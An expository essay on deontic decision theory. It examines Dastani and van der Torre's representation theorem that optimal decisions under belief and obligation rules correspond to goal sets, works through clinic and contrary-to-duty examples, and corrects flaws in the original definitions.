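# Whether an agent that makes optimal decisions acts as if it maximises a set of normative goals

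## Decisions, obligations, goals and the phrase "as if"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions, given what it believes and values. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. In the prevailing version of the theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence have often instead modelled an agent as having goals and looking for a plan that achieves them.

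In *What Is a Normative Goal?*, Mehdi Dastani and Leendert van der Torre (2002) described an agent whose choices follow from rules about what it believes and rules about what it ought to do. They argued that if such an agent makes optimal decisions, it acts as if it were maximising the set of normative goals it achieves. A normative goal is, roughly, a goal that comes from an obligation. "As if" means only that the agent makes the choices it would make if it pursued those goals. The agent itself may contain no list of goals.

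### Desire, obligation, goal, intention

Suppose an employee who starts work at nine would like to sleep until ten. This is a desire, something she would welcome whether or not she acts on it. Her contract gives her an obligation to be at her desk at nine, even if she doesn't welcome it. Neither the desire nor the obligation determines what she will do. If she decides to keep to the contract, she adopts a goal, something she sets out to bring about, such as being up at half past seven. The example comes from *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002), where the nine o'clock start is a sufficient reason for adopting that goal. Once she has settled on a plan, such as setting the alarm and catching the 8.20 train, and has stopped weighing alternatives, she has an intention. The plan gives her further goals, such as buying a ticket.

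A goal can come from a desire, an obligation or a plan already under way, and one cannot tell which from the goal alone. An employee who gets up at half past seven because she loves the early light behaves, at that moment, much like one who gets up then because of her contract.

Agent designers have drawn some of these distinctions firmly. The belief-desire-intention approach builds software agents out of components with those names. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* quotes Rao and Georgeff, who held in 1991 that intention has "equal status" with belief and desire and cannot be reduced to them. Designers gave less attention to the step at which a desire or an obligation becomes a goal, which Dastani and van der Torre were trying to make precise.

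### What a representation theorem does

One can use expected utility theory to work out what an agent should prefer, given its probabilities and utilities, or to work out which probabilities and utilities would account for the preferences it has. A representation theorem serves the second purpose. It is a proof that choices or preferences that meet stated conditions can be described as maximising something.

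The best known such theorem is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their agent compares lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability attached to each. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, the preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
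- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks *A*, *B* and *C* in that order, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between *B* and a gamble with chance *p* of *A* and chance 1 − *p* of *C*.
- Independence: *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when a gamble with some positive chance of *A*, and otherwise *C*, is at least as good as the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*.

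If the axioms hold, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery *L* with prizes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, that expected utility is

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

A small example shows how the proof works. A lottery pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. Let 100 dollars have utility 0 and 300 dollars have utility 1. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between 100 and 300 dollars exactly as good as 200 dollars for certain. Suppose that gamble has a 0.7 chance of paying 300 dollars, so 200 dollars has utility 0.7. By independence, replacing the 200-dollar prize in the lottery with that gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The only prizes are now 100 and 300 dollars, and the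 chance of winning 300 dollars is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44, which is also the original lottery's expected utility.

Every lottery over these prizes can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of winning 300 dollars, and an agent that obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by that chance. This agent would choose 200 dollars for certain (equivalent to a 0.7 chance) over the lottery (0.44), even though it has not been told about utility.

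The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 50, the three prizes have utilities of 50, 57 and 60, and the lottery has 54.4, still below the utility of the certain 200 dollars. Utility is therefore unique only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, like temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Other changes of scale do make a difference, even when they leave the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, in its *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* series, has a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If being dry and unencumbered has utility 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same ranking,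 but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes alone therefore does not determine what to do under uncertainty, and a decision theory without numbers needs some other way of comparing actions.

In 1954, Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world, such as whether the next egg for an omelette is rotten. He proved that if preferences among such acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, they yield a unique probability function as well as a utility function.

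None of this requires the agent to calculate anything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility" and need not have the concept. In that entry, expected utility is a standard for judging the results of a decision procedure, and the procedure might be habit, advice or a rule of thumb.

### Rules in place of numbers

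To apply expected utility theory, one needs a probability and a utility for every relevant outcome. People seldom have these. They have generic preferences ("I would rather take the train than drive") and conditional ones ("if it rains, I want to be indoors"), and they explain their decisions in the same terms. The problem is worse for a machine that acts on its own, since it will encounter situations for which nobody has specified probabilities and utilities.

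Goals are much easier to supply than utilities, and planning programs could search for ways to reach them. But a goal only separates outcomes that meet it from those that do not. If two plans both reach the goal, or if no plan does, the goal provides no basis for preferring one plan to another. Wellman and Doyle concluded in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals, as planning researchers usually conceive them, are not a sufficient basis for choosing actions. They considered utilities more adequate but lacking many of the computational advantages of goals.

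Qualitative decision theory was an attempt to combine elements of both. It uses rules, rankings or orders of plausibility in place of numerical probabilities and utilities. Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason made the case for the field in 1999. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?* [sic], a companion to the paper on normative goals, Dastani and van der Torre adopt Doyle and Thomason's view that classical decision theory should be reunited with the alternatives developed alongside it.

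They also adopt Thomason's complaint that classical decision theory neglects inference, and they illustrate the kind of inference he meant. An agent believes that it is thirsty and desires a drink, so it concludes that it should go to the pub. It then learns that the pub is closed, and concludes that it should go to the shop instead. The agent has only added a belief, but its earlier conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so a logic of practical decisions must be of another kind.

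In a 1994 paper that the companion cites, Craig Boutilier used modal logic, which adds operators such as "the agent believes that" to ordinary sentences. Dastani and van der Torre chose rules instead. They point out that modal logic has well-known trouble with conditionals, and that practical reasoning looks like a matter of applying rules. Rules are also compact. An agent with twenty independent yes-or-no choices has over a million combinations to consider, but a handful of rules may be enough to describe what it believes and wants, although finding the best combination is still difficult.

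### Why designers added obligations

In *How to decide what to do?*, Dastani, Hulstijn and Torre (2004) compared decision models that differ widely in form and found that all of them represent both information and motivation. Classical theory represents information as probabilities and motivation as utilities. In a belief-desire-intention agent, beliefs represent information, and desires and intentions represent motivation.

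This leaves out demands that come from other people. The employee's nine o'clock start did not come from anything she wanted. The designer could include it in her utility function, since expected utility theory does not limit what an agent may prefer, but would then lose track of where the demand came from and be unable to adjust its weight separately. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) gave a broader motive in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*. They reasoned that because norms are a key element of human social intelligence, they may also be essential for artificial agents that collaborate with humans.

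An early design along these lines was BOID, short for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues gave each of the four its own component and added mechanisms for resolving conflicts between their outputs. How an agent resolves these conflicts determines its type. In a social agent, obligations override desires, so an employee who wants to sleep until ten but is obliged to be at work at nine arrives at nine. If her desires overrode her obligations, she would sleep until ten. Agents in such a system can therefore violate obligations, and the designer decides how strongly obligations count against an agent's other motives.

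### The claim of 2002

*What Is a Normative Goal?* uses only beliefs and obligations. Dastani and van der Torre presented the paper at RASTA 2002, a workshop on regulated agent systems, and Springer published it in the post-proceedings in 2004. The subtitle, "Towards Goal-based Normative Agent Architectures", reflects their aim of designing agents that derive goals from norms and then act on them. The companion paper uses desires instead of obligations and extends the argument to groups, which on its account act as if they were maximising joint goals.

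The claim is that an agent that makes optimal decisions acts as if it maximises a set of normative goals. The agent considers what it expects to happen under each decision it could take. A decision leaves an obligation unreached if the obligation applies and the agent does not expect to fulfil it. A decision is optimal if no alternative does better on unreached obligations, given which obligations matter more. Suppose the employee has to be at her desk by nine and has to phone her manager if she is late. She gets up at half past seven and arrives on time. An observer can credit her with the goal of being at her desk by nine, an obligation she met, and the goal of not being late, since lateness would have required her to phone. She acts as if she had these goals, but she would have acted the same way if she had compared her options by their unreached obligations and never thought of goals.

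The companion paper also claims the converse, that agents which maximise their sets of achieved goals are rational by the theory's own standard. The converse is more useful than the original claim to someone who wants to build an agent.

Dastani and van der Torre call their result a representation theorem, and it does resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, though less closely than the shared name suggests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences and derive a utility function that they did not assume at the outset. The goals in the companion paper are derived from the agent's decision together with rules the theorist has already given it. Dastani and van der Torre thought their method more interesting than their formal results, and wrote that the theory rests on "several ad hoc choices". One of these is that other considerations can override desires but not beliefs. The obvious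 fix, letting them override beliefs too, leads to wishful thinking, in which an agent comes to believe what it would like to be true.

Three questions about the claim need separate answers. The first is whether the theorem is true, which depends on the exact definitions of a decision, an obligation and a goal, and on whether the proof covers maximising goals or only reaching them. The second is what it implies about the agent if it is true. The goals might be somewhere in the agent's workings or only in an observer's description of its conduct, and a correct proof could be compatible with either. The third is what it permits a designer to do. She would like to build a program that generates goals from obligations and then plans to reach them, and to be confident that it will decide as well as one that compares every option. Researchers still work on versions of that problem. Pardo and Strasser,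 in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, want an agent to derive its goals from norms at the planning stage, because an agent that revises its goals while carrying out a plan may by then have broken a norm in a way it could have foreseen.

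## A decision theory made of belief rules and obligation rules

The exact definitions below, needed to check the theorem, come from Dastani and van der Torre's companion paper on joint goals. They are stated here for a single agent, with obligation rules in place of desire rules.

### The parts of a decision problem

Dastani and van der Torre use two lists of yes-or-no statements to separate what is up to the agent from what is not. The agent makes a decision variable true or false by choosing, and it can influence a world parameter at most indirectly. In their example, a program upgrades a computer system. Whether to upgrade at a given hour is a decision variable, and whether the software company allows it is a world parameter.

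Suppose a clinic has a software agent that handles patients' records. The agent can upload the records to an outside diagnostic service (*u*) or not, and it can send the patients notices (*i*) or not. These are its decision variables. The world parameters are whether outsiders have the records (*shared*), whether there is a diagnosis (*diagnosis*) and whether the patients know about the sharing (*notified*). The rest of the agent's problem has five parts:

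- Facts, *F*: statements about world parameters that the agent takes as given. Here there are none.
- Belief rules, *B*: a rule *x* ⇒ *y* means that the agent expects *y* when *x* holds. This agent has *u* ⇒ *shared*, *u* ⇒ *diagnosis*, ¬*u* ⇒ ¬*shared* and *i* ⇒ *notified*, where ¬ means "not".
- Obligation rules, *O*: a rule *x* ⇒ *y* means that the agent ought to see to it that *y* when *x* holds. O1 is ⊤ ⇒ ¬*shared*, O2 is *shared* ⇒ *notified*, and O3 is ⊤ ⇒ *diagnosis*. The sign ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so O1 and O3 apply in every situation.
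- A total priority order on the obligation rules: of any two, one ranks higher.
- An initial decision, δ⁰: whatever the agent has already settled on. Here it is empty.

The conclusion of a belief rule has to be about world parameters, so the agent has no beliefs about its own choices. A footnote in the companion paper explains that if the agent had the rule ⊤ ⇒ *u*, a belief that it will upload, then every decision would have uploading among its expected consequences, and the agent would have to dismiss not uploading as contradictory before weighing it. The conclusion of an obligation rule can be about world parameters or the agent's choices. The clinic could oblige the agent to make sure that the patients know (⊤ ⇒ *notified*), or just to send the notices (⊤ ⇒ *i*), whatever the result.

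### What the agent expects to happen

A decision, δ, is any set of sentences about the decision variables that includes the initial decision. It need not settle every variable. The set {*u*} settles the upload but leaves the notices open, and the empty set leaves both open.

To work out what a decision would lead to, the agent starts from the facts and the decision and applies its belief rules round after round:

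$$E^0 = F \cup \delta, \qquad E^{k} = E^{k-1} \cup \{\,y : (x \Rightarrow y) \in B \text{ and } E^{k-1} \text{ implies } x\,\}$$

When a round adds nothing new, the resulting set is the extension, $E_B(F \cup \delta)$, which contains exactly the decision's expected consequences. For {*u*, *i*}, the first round adds *shared*, *diagnosis* and *notified*, and the second adds nothing.

The agent applies its rules only from condition to conclusion. Suppose the clinic's firewall blocks all outgoing records, so that ¬*shared* is a fact. In ordinary logic, "if *u* then *shared*" and ¬*shared* together imply ¬*u*, but the agent does not draw this conclusion from its rule. To find out that it cannot upload, it has to try the decision {*u*}, which gives an extension containing both *shared* and ¬*shared*. A decision is feasible if its extension contains no contradiction, so {*u*} is not feasible.

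This is a strict test, because no belief rule can override another. Suppose the designer had written ⊤ ⇒ ¬*shared* (records normally stay private) instead of ¬*u* ⇒ ¬*shared*. A person would treat uploading as an exception to this rule. The agent would find that {*u*} leads to a contradiction, and would never upload. The designer therefore has to write each exception into the rule.

Dastani and van der Torre kept belief rules this rigid to avoid wishful thinking. If obligations could override beliefs, O1 could cancel the rule *u* ⇒ *shared*. The agent would then upload the records, expect them to stay private, and find no unmet obligations.

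### Unreached, violated and reached obligations

For each obligation rule *x* ⇒ *y*, the agent looks at the expected consequences of a decision. If they do not imply *x*, the decision does not trigger the obligation. If they imply both *x* and *y*, the decision reaches it, and if they imply *x* and ¬*y*, the decision violates it. There remains the case in which they imply *x* and leave *y* open. Dastani and van der Torre group this case with violation. An obligation is unreached if the expected consequences imply its condition but not its conclusion:

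$$U(\delta) = \{\,(x \Rightarrow y) \in O : E_B(F \cup \delta) \text{ implies } x \text{ but not } y\,\}$$

For the clinic's agent, the main decisions compare as follows. Every violated obligation is also unreached.

| Decision | Expected consequences | O1: not shared | O2: if shared, notified | O3: diagnosis | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*u*} | shared, diagnosis | violated | unreached | reached | {O1, O2} |
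| {*u*, *i*} | shared, diagnosis, notified | violated | reached | reached | {O1} |
| {¬*u*} | not shared | reached | not triggered | unreached | {O3} |
| {¬*u*, *i*} | not shared, notified | reached | not triggered | unreached | {O3} |
| empty | none | unreached | not triggered | unreached | {O1, O3} |

If the agent does not upload, it leaves O3 unreached but does not violate it, because none of its beliefs rules out a diagnosis from somewhere else. An agent that compared decisions by the obligations they violate would therefore never upload, however much the clinic cared about diagnosis, because {¬*u*} violates nothing. The empty decision violates nothing either, so by this standard an agent that never decided anything would do nothing wrong.

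Comparing decisions by the obligations they reach creates another problem. The decision {*u*, *i*} reaches O2, but {¬*u*} does not because it never triggers O2. An agent that ranked O2 first would therefore share the records so that it could reach O2 by notifying people. Comparing decisions by their unreached obligations avoids both problems.

Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, had already drawn a related distinction between diagnosing past conduct, which separates violations from non-violations, and making a decision about the future, which separates fulfilled goals from unfulfilled ones. The clinic's agent is making a decision about the future. One drawback of the choice is that the agent treats doubt about whether it will meet an obligation exactly like certainty that it won't. If the designer added the belief ¬*u* ⇒ ¬*diagnosis*, which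 rules out a diagnosis from elsewhere, the agent would judge {¬*u*} no worse than before.

### Comparing decisions

The agent now has a set of unreached obligations for each decision, but its priority order ranks single rules. Dastani and van der Torre lift the order from rules to sets. A set *S* is at least as serious as a set *S′* if, for every rule that only *S′* contains, there is a higher-ranked rule that only *S* contains:

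$$S \succeq S' \iff \text{for every } r' \in S' \setminus S \text{ there is an } r \in S \setminus S' \text{ with } r > r'$$

Because the order on rules is total, the more serious of two sets is the one that contains the highest-ranked rule they do not share.

One decision is at least as good as another if its set of unreached obligations is no more serious than the other's. A decision is optimal if it is feasible and no feasible decision is better. An agent that always makes optimal decisions is called a BO rational agent, where "BO" stands for beliefs and obligations.

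Suppose the clinic ranks diagnosis above privacy, so O3 > O1. Uploading with notices leaves {O1} unreached, and not uploading leaves {O3} unreached. The highest-ranked rule on which these sets differ is O3, so not uploading is worse. Uploading without notices leaves {O1, O2} unreached, which is also worse than {O1} because it adds O2. Uploading with notices, {*u*, *i*}, is therefore optimal.

If instead O1 > O3, {¬*u*} and {¬*u*, *i*} are both optimal. Notices about sharing that never happened would only confuse the patients, but no obligation rule counts against sending them. The rank of O2 does not affect either result.

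Two decisions tie only if they leave the same obligations unreached, so all of an agent's optimal decisions have the same set *U*. Since a finite list of rules has only finitely many subsets, an optimal decision exists whenever a feasible one does.

An obligation outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones. If O1 ranks first and the clinic adds fifty lower obligations, all of which the agent could meet by uploading, the agent still does not upload. We can reproduce this comparison with numerical weights by giving the lowest rule 1, the next 2, the next 4 and so on, so that each weight exceeds the sum of all those below it. With O1 > O2 > O3, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. The weights of the unreached obligations then add up to 6 for {*u*}, 4 for {*u*, *i*}, 1 for {¬*u*} and 5 for the empty decision. The agent picks {¬*u*} because it has the smallest total.

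So the ranking is equivalent to a very restricted kind of utility function. A designer who thinks that breaking ten minor rules together is worse than breaking one major rule cannot get this by reordering the rules. She could add a rule, ranked above the major one, that requires the agent to meet at least one of the ten. A few additions like that would remove much of the compactness that made rules attractive.

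An agent of this kind can also do better by keeping an obligation from applying. Suppose a pharmacy's agent ought to accept a delivery of vaccine and, if it accepts, ought to keep the vaccine cold, but the refrigerator is broken. Accepting the delivery leaves the second obligation unreached, while refusing it leaves only the first unreached. If the obligation to keep the vaccine cold ranks higher, the agent refuses the delivery, which seems right.

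The worked example in the companion paper has the same structure but uses letters for the statements. It gives the wrong sets of unreached rules for the decisions {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*}. Under the definitions, each of these decisions leaves only the rule ⊤ ⇒ *b* unreached. The corrected set is also consistent with the paper's conclusion that {*a*, *c*} is better than {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

Thomason had asked for practical reasoning in which a new belief can overturn an old conclusion. The extension doesn't behave like this, since adding a fact or a choice never removes an expected consequence. A new fact can still reverse a conclusion by changing how decisions compare. Suppose O3 again ranks above O1, so the agent is going to upload, and a diagnosis then arrives from the patient's family doctor. Now that *diagnosis* is a fact, {¬*u*} leaves no obligation unreached, and the agent keeps the records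 private.

### Obligations that apply after a violation

O2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once the agent has violated another obligation. O1 forbids sharing, and O2 requires that the patients know about it if it happens anyway. Such obligations have long been a problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

The standard example is a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In Boutilier's version, from *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say that she is coming. If she does not buy it, she ought not to call. She does not buy it.

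Two inferences give opposite answers about whether she ought to call. She ought to buy the ticket, and if she buys it she ought to call, so it seems that she ought to call. This inference, called deontic detachment, combines a conditional obligation with another obligation. But if she does not buy the ticket she ought not to call, and she has not bought it, so it seems that she ought not to call. This inference, called factual detachment, combines a conditional obligation with a fact. No extension of standard deontic logic can have both inferences as theorems, though each looks harmless.

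Boutilier dealt with the puzzle by ranking possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, from more to less ideal. "If *A*, then ideally *B*" is true when *B* holds in the most ideal of the worlds where *A* holds. Given Arabella's duties, the worlds where she visits and calls rank highest. Worlds where she does neither rank lower, and worlds where she calls but does not visit rank lower still. So ideally she calls. But given that she has no ticket, the relevant worlds are the most ideal of those where she has none, and in these she does not call. Boutilier cites the slogan "make the best of a bad situation" for this strategy.

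The rules give the same order. If Arabella buys the ticket and calls, she leaves no obligation unreached. If she does neither, she leaves the obligation to buy the ticket unreached, and if she only calls, she also leaves the obligation not to call unreached. Once her decision not to buy is part of the initial decision, she can no longer choose to buy and call, and her best remaining option is not to call. Similarly, an agent that has already uploaded the records has the initial decision {*u*} and will send the notices whatever the ranking. No contradiction arises, because the theory only compares decisions and has no step that derives the sentence "Arabella ought to call".

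The two approaches treat irrelevant facts differently. In Boutilier's logic, the conclusion that Arabella ought not to call no longer follows once we add that it will rain, because the premises don't guarantee that her obligations stay the same when it rains. To recover the conclusion, Boutilier used System Z, which treats every world as being as ideal as the stated obligations allow. However, System Z may rank a world that violates several obligations of the same priority no lower than a world that violates one of them. In the theory made of belief rules and obligation rules, an obligation rule applies whenever its condition holds, whether or not it rains, and each further unreached obligation makes a decision worse.

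Rankings of worlds also produce odd obligations. Whatever is true in all the most ideal worlds counts as ideal, so if you ought to help someone, you also ought to help or kill them. Boutilier pointed out that this is less alarming if we read it only as a description of ideal worlds, since a world where we kill the person is not among the most ideal. A rule-based agent doesn't have this problem because its obligations are just the rules its designer wrote down.

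A ranking of worlds can more easily leave some comparisons open. Arabella's duties do not determine whether visiting without calling is worse than staying at home, and Boutilier's logic does not require an answer. With a total priority order, someone has to rank the two obligations even when there is no good reason to put either first.

### Likelihood, causes and time

The belief rules can't express degrees of belief. If records leak from the diagnostic service once in a million uploads, the designer must either give the agent the rule *u* ⇒ *shared*, which makes it treat a leak as certain, or leave the rule out, in which case it doesn't consider a leak at all.

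In *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation* (1993), the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an account of obligation that does include likelihood. He interpreted "you ought to do *A* if *C*" to mean that, given *C*, doing *A* has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. Instead of exact probabilities, he gave each possible world a whole-number degree of surprise, with 0 for a serious possibility and each further unit standing for a much smaller probability. He then rated the worlds as very undesirable (−1), bearable (0) or very desirable (+1).

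One example is the advice "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". Rain from a clear sky has a surprise of 1, and being in the rain without an umbrella has a utility of −1. On a cloudy day, rain is a serious possibility. If you take the umbrella, every serious possibility is bearable, so the act rates 0. If you leave it to chance whether you have one, getting soaked is a serious possibility, so the act rates −1. Pearl chose a cautious rule that gives a rating of −1 whenever there is a serious chance of disaster, even if there is an equally serious chance of triumph. Since 0 is higher than −1, you ought to take the umbrella.

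Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, also included likelihood, by combining statements about what is preferable with statements about what is normal. Dastani and van der Torre's model has no counterpart to this, which is a serious gap for an agent whose main obligations concern rare accidents. Pearl's account, however, covers only obligations to avoid danger and pursue safety. He set aside obligations that come from other people's expectations, and the clinic's rules about privacy and notices look more like these.

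Pearl's umbrella example also implies that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain, which he called useless advice. His rankings contain no information about what the agent can control, and he would have added that information to the causal part of the theory. Dastani and van der Torre avoid the problem because their decisions can contain only decision variables, and rain would be a world parameter.

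Belief rules are more exposed to another of Pearl's points, about the difference between seeing and doing. Finding the ground wet tells you something about how it got wet, but watering it yourself does not. Suppose a rule-based agent has two reasonable beliefs, *water* ⇒ *wet* and *wet* ⇒ *rained*. When it considers watering the garden, it applies both rules in turn and expects that it will have rained. Pearl used a diagram of causes to block this inference. Here the designer has to block it by hand, for example by restricting the second rule to cases in which nobody has watered the ground.

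Dastani and van der Torre also left out time, scheduling and the process of deciding, as classical decision theory does. Their definitions determine which decision is optimal but don't provide a way to find it. Pearl noticed that people almost never mention time when they say what someone ought to do, and took this as a sign that listeners can reconstruct it when they need it. The clinic's agent chooses *u* and *i* together, as one decision. To model a sequence of choices, one would have to apply the theory again at each step, with the earlier choices as the initial decision. If the clinic wants patients to hear about an upload before it happens, the designer has to add a new statement, "notified beforehand", and a further belief rule so that the agent connects it with *notified*.

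## The proof that optimal decisions are decisions for a set of goals

The definitions so far identify an agent's best decisions without using goals. Dastani and van der Torre then introduce goals by taking a decision and sorting the agent's rules according to what happens to each rule under that decision.

### Positive and negative goals

Take any decision and work out its expected consequences. If they imply both the condition and the conclusion of an obligation rule, the conclusion is a positive goal. If they do not imply the condition, the condition is a negative goal, something for the agent to avoid bringing about. An unreached obligation contributes no goal. In symbols, the goal set that we read off a decision δ is a pair ⟨*G*⁺, *G*⁻⟩, where

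$$G^+ = \{\,y : (x \Rightarrow y) \in O \text{ and } E_B(F \cup \delta) \text{ implies both } x \text{ and } y\,\}$$

$$G^- = \{\,x : (x \Rightarrow y) \in O \text{ and } E_B(F \cup \delta) \text{ does not imply } x\,\}$$

For the clinic's agent, which can upload records (*u*) and send notices (*i*), the goals depend on whether diagnosis (O3) or privacy (O1) ranks higher:

| Ranking | Optimal decisions | Positive goals | Negative goals |
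|---|---|---|---|
| O3 above O1 | {*u*, *i*} | notified, diagnosis | none |
| O1 above O3 | {¬*u*} and {¬*u*, *i*} | not shared | shared |

When diagnosis ranks higher, the agent triggers all three obligations, so it has nothing to avoid. It fulfils the obligations to notify patients of any sharing (O2) and to get a diagnosis (O3), and their conclusions become its positive goals. Privacy is not among its goals, although the agent was obliged to protect it and gave it up only to get a diagnosis.

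When privacy ranks higher, "not shared" as a positive goal differs from "shared" as a negative one, because avoiding something is easier than making sure of its opposite. The empty decision leaves everything open, so the agent expects neither that the records will be shared nor that they will stay private. This decision therefore avoids the negative goal but does not reach the positive one. Dastani and van der Torre describe negative goals as constraints on the search for a decision. The agent looks for ways to reach its positive goals and discards any that would bring about a negative one.

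A decision is a decision for ⟨*G*⁺, *G*⁻⟩ if its expected consequences imply every sentence in *G*⁺ and none in *G*⁻. Whether a decision meets a goal set doesn't depend on where the goal set came from. The clinic's agent expects a diagnosis only if it uploads and expects the patients to know only if it sends notices, so the feasible decisions that meet the goals "notified" and "diagnosis" are those that commit it to uploading and sending notices. The feasible decisions that meet the other goal set are those that commit it to not uploading. In both cases, these are exactly the optimal decisions.

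The companion paper also defines a goal set in general, without starting from a decision. The definition takes a single collection of rules and uses their conclusions as positive goals and their conditions as negative goals. This cannot be right as printed, because under O3 the agent would have to get a diagnosis and avoid ⊤, which is true whatever the agent does. The definition needs two collections, one of rules to fulfil and one of rules to leave untriggered. The theorem does not depend on this definition, but a program that generated candidate goals from the rules would.

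### The proof for a single agent

For a single agent, a feasible decision is optimal if and only if it is a decision for a set of goals derived from some optimal decision.

One direction is immediate. Suppose δ is optimal. Let its positive goals be everything that its expected consequences imply, and its negative goals everything that they do not imply. Then δ meets these goals.

For the converse, let δ* be an optimal decision and let δ be any feasible decision that meets the goals derived from δ*. We have to show that δ is optimal too. Let *x* ⇒ *y* be any obligation that δ* does not leave unreached.

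- If δ* does not trigger the obligation, *x* is a negative goal. Since δ meets the goals, it does not trigger the obligation either, so it does not leave it unreached.
- If δ* triggers and fulfils the obligation, *y* is a positive goal. Since δ meets the goals, the agent expects *y* under δ, and an obligation whose conclusion the agent expects cannot be unreached.

So δ leaves an obligation unreached only if δ* does as well:

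$$U(\delta) \subseteq U(\delta^*)$$

If δ left fewer obligations unreached than δ*, it would be strictly better, because a set of unreached obligations is more serious than any smaller set inside it. But δ* is optimal, so no feasible decision is better. Therefore δ and δ* leave the same obligations unreached, and δ is also optimal.

The two decisions need not deal with each obligation in the same way. Suppose anyone who borrows a car ought to fill the tank. If a driver borrows the car and fills the tank, her decision gives her the positive goal of a full tank. If she instead fills the tank without borrowing the car, she still meets that goal, although the obligation does not apply to her. The proof allows for this because neither decision leaves the obligation unreached.

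The converse holds only for feasible decisions, but Dastani and van der Torre leave the word "feasible" out of their definition of a goal-based decision. For example, the decision {*u*, ¬*u*} is to upload the records and not to upload them. Its expected consequences contain a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including "notified" and "diagnosis". When diagnosis ranks above privacy, there are no negative goals for this decision to violate, so by the printed definition it is a decision for the optimal goals. It also leaves no obligation unreached, so it would be better than any decision the agent could actually carry out.

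The problem does not arise when privacy ranks higher, because the contradictory decision implies "shared", which is then a negative goal. A contradictory decision can therefore count as goal-based only when there are no negative goals, which is always the case for an agent whose obligations are all unconditional. Requiring goal-based decisions to be feasible solves the problem and fits the rest of the theory, where an agent selects only feasible decisions.

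### What the agent maximises

The proof is about meeting a set of goals, but the claim was that the agent acts as if it *maximises* the set of goals it achieves. This most naturally means that it reaches as many positive goals as it can, which a BO rational agent does not do. Suppose that if a builder takes a job, she ought to finish on time, stay within the budget and keep the noise down, and that she can manage any two of these but not all three.

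- If she takes the job, she reaches two positive goals and leaves one obligation unreached.
- If she declines it, she reaches no positive goals and leaves no obligation unreached.

Declining is optimal however the builder ranks her three obligations, because avoiding an obligation's condition counts as much as fulfilling the obligation. Counting them equally is often sensible, as when the pharmacy's agent refused vaccine that it could not keep cold. But it is odd to say that the builder maximises her achieved goals by declining, unless "achieving" goals includes avoiding their conditions.

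Suppose we also count negative goals. The builder who declines the job avoids three obligations, but all three have the same condition, so she has only one negative goal, which is to avoid taking the job. She still has fewer goals than if she had taken it.

Comparing goal sets by inclusion does not work either. On this comparison, one set is larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Replace the clinic's rules with two others, ⊤ ⇒ *notified* and *shared* ⇒ *notified*. If the agent uploads the records and sends notices, it fulfils both rules, and its only goal is "notified". If it sends notices without uploading, it has the positive goal "notified" and the negative goal "shared". The second goal set is therefore larger. Yet both decisions leave nothing unreached, so both are optimal and, by the theory's standard, equally rational.

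The claim is true if we count rules instead of goals. Each obligation rule is unreached, fulfilled or untriggered. An agent that minimises its unreached rules in order of priority therefore maximises the set of rules it fulfils or leaves untriggered, in the same order. With the weights from the previous section (4 for O1, 2 for O2 and 1 for O3), the clinic's agent scores 6 for not uploading, because it gets 4 for fulfilling O1 and 2 for leaving O2 untriggered. It scores 3 for uploading with notices, which fulfils O2 and O3. So it chooses not to upload, although that decision has one positive goal and uploading with notices has two.

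Optimal decisions maximise in this sense by definition. The theorem adds that some set of goals is enough to identify a decision as optimal. Choosing the right set requires the priority order on the rules, which the goals do not contain.

One can at least make that choice without going back to the decisions. For a goal set derived from a decision, an obligation is unreached exactly when its conclusion is not among the positive goals and its condition is not among the negative goals. So anyone who has the rules can work out the unreached obligations from the goals and use them to rank the goal sets.

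### Decisions that are not optimal

Dastani and van der Torre state the theorem more generally, so that it also applies to agents that select decisions in other ways. They call a set of decisions *U*-closed if it contains every decision that has the same unreached rules as one of its members. Their theorem is that for any *U*-closed set of feasible decisions, a decision belongs to the set exactly when it meets a goal set derived from one of the set's members.

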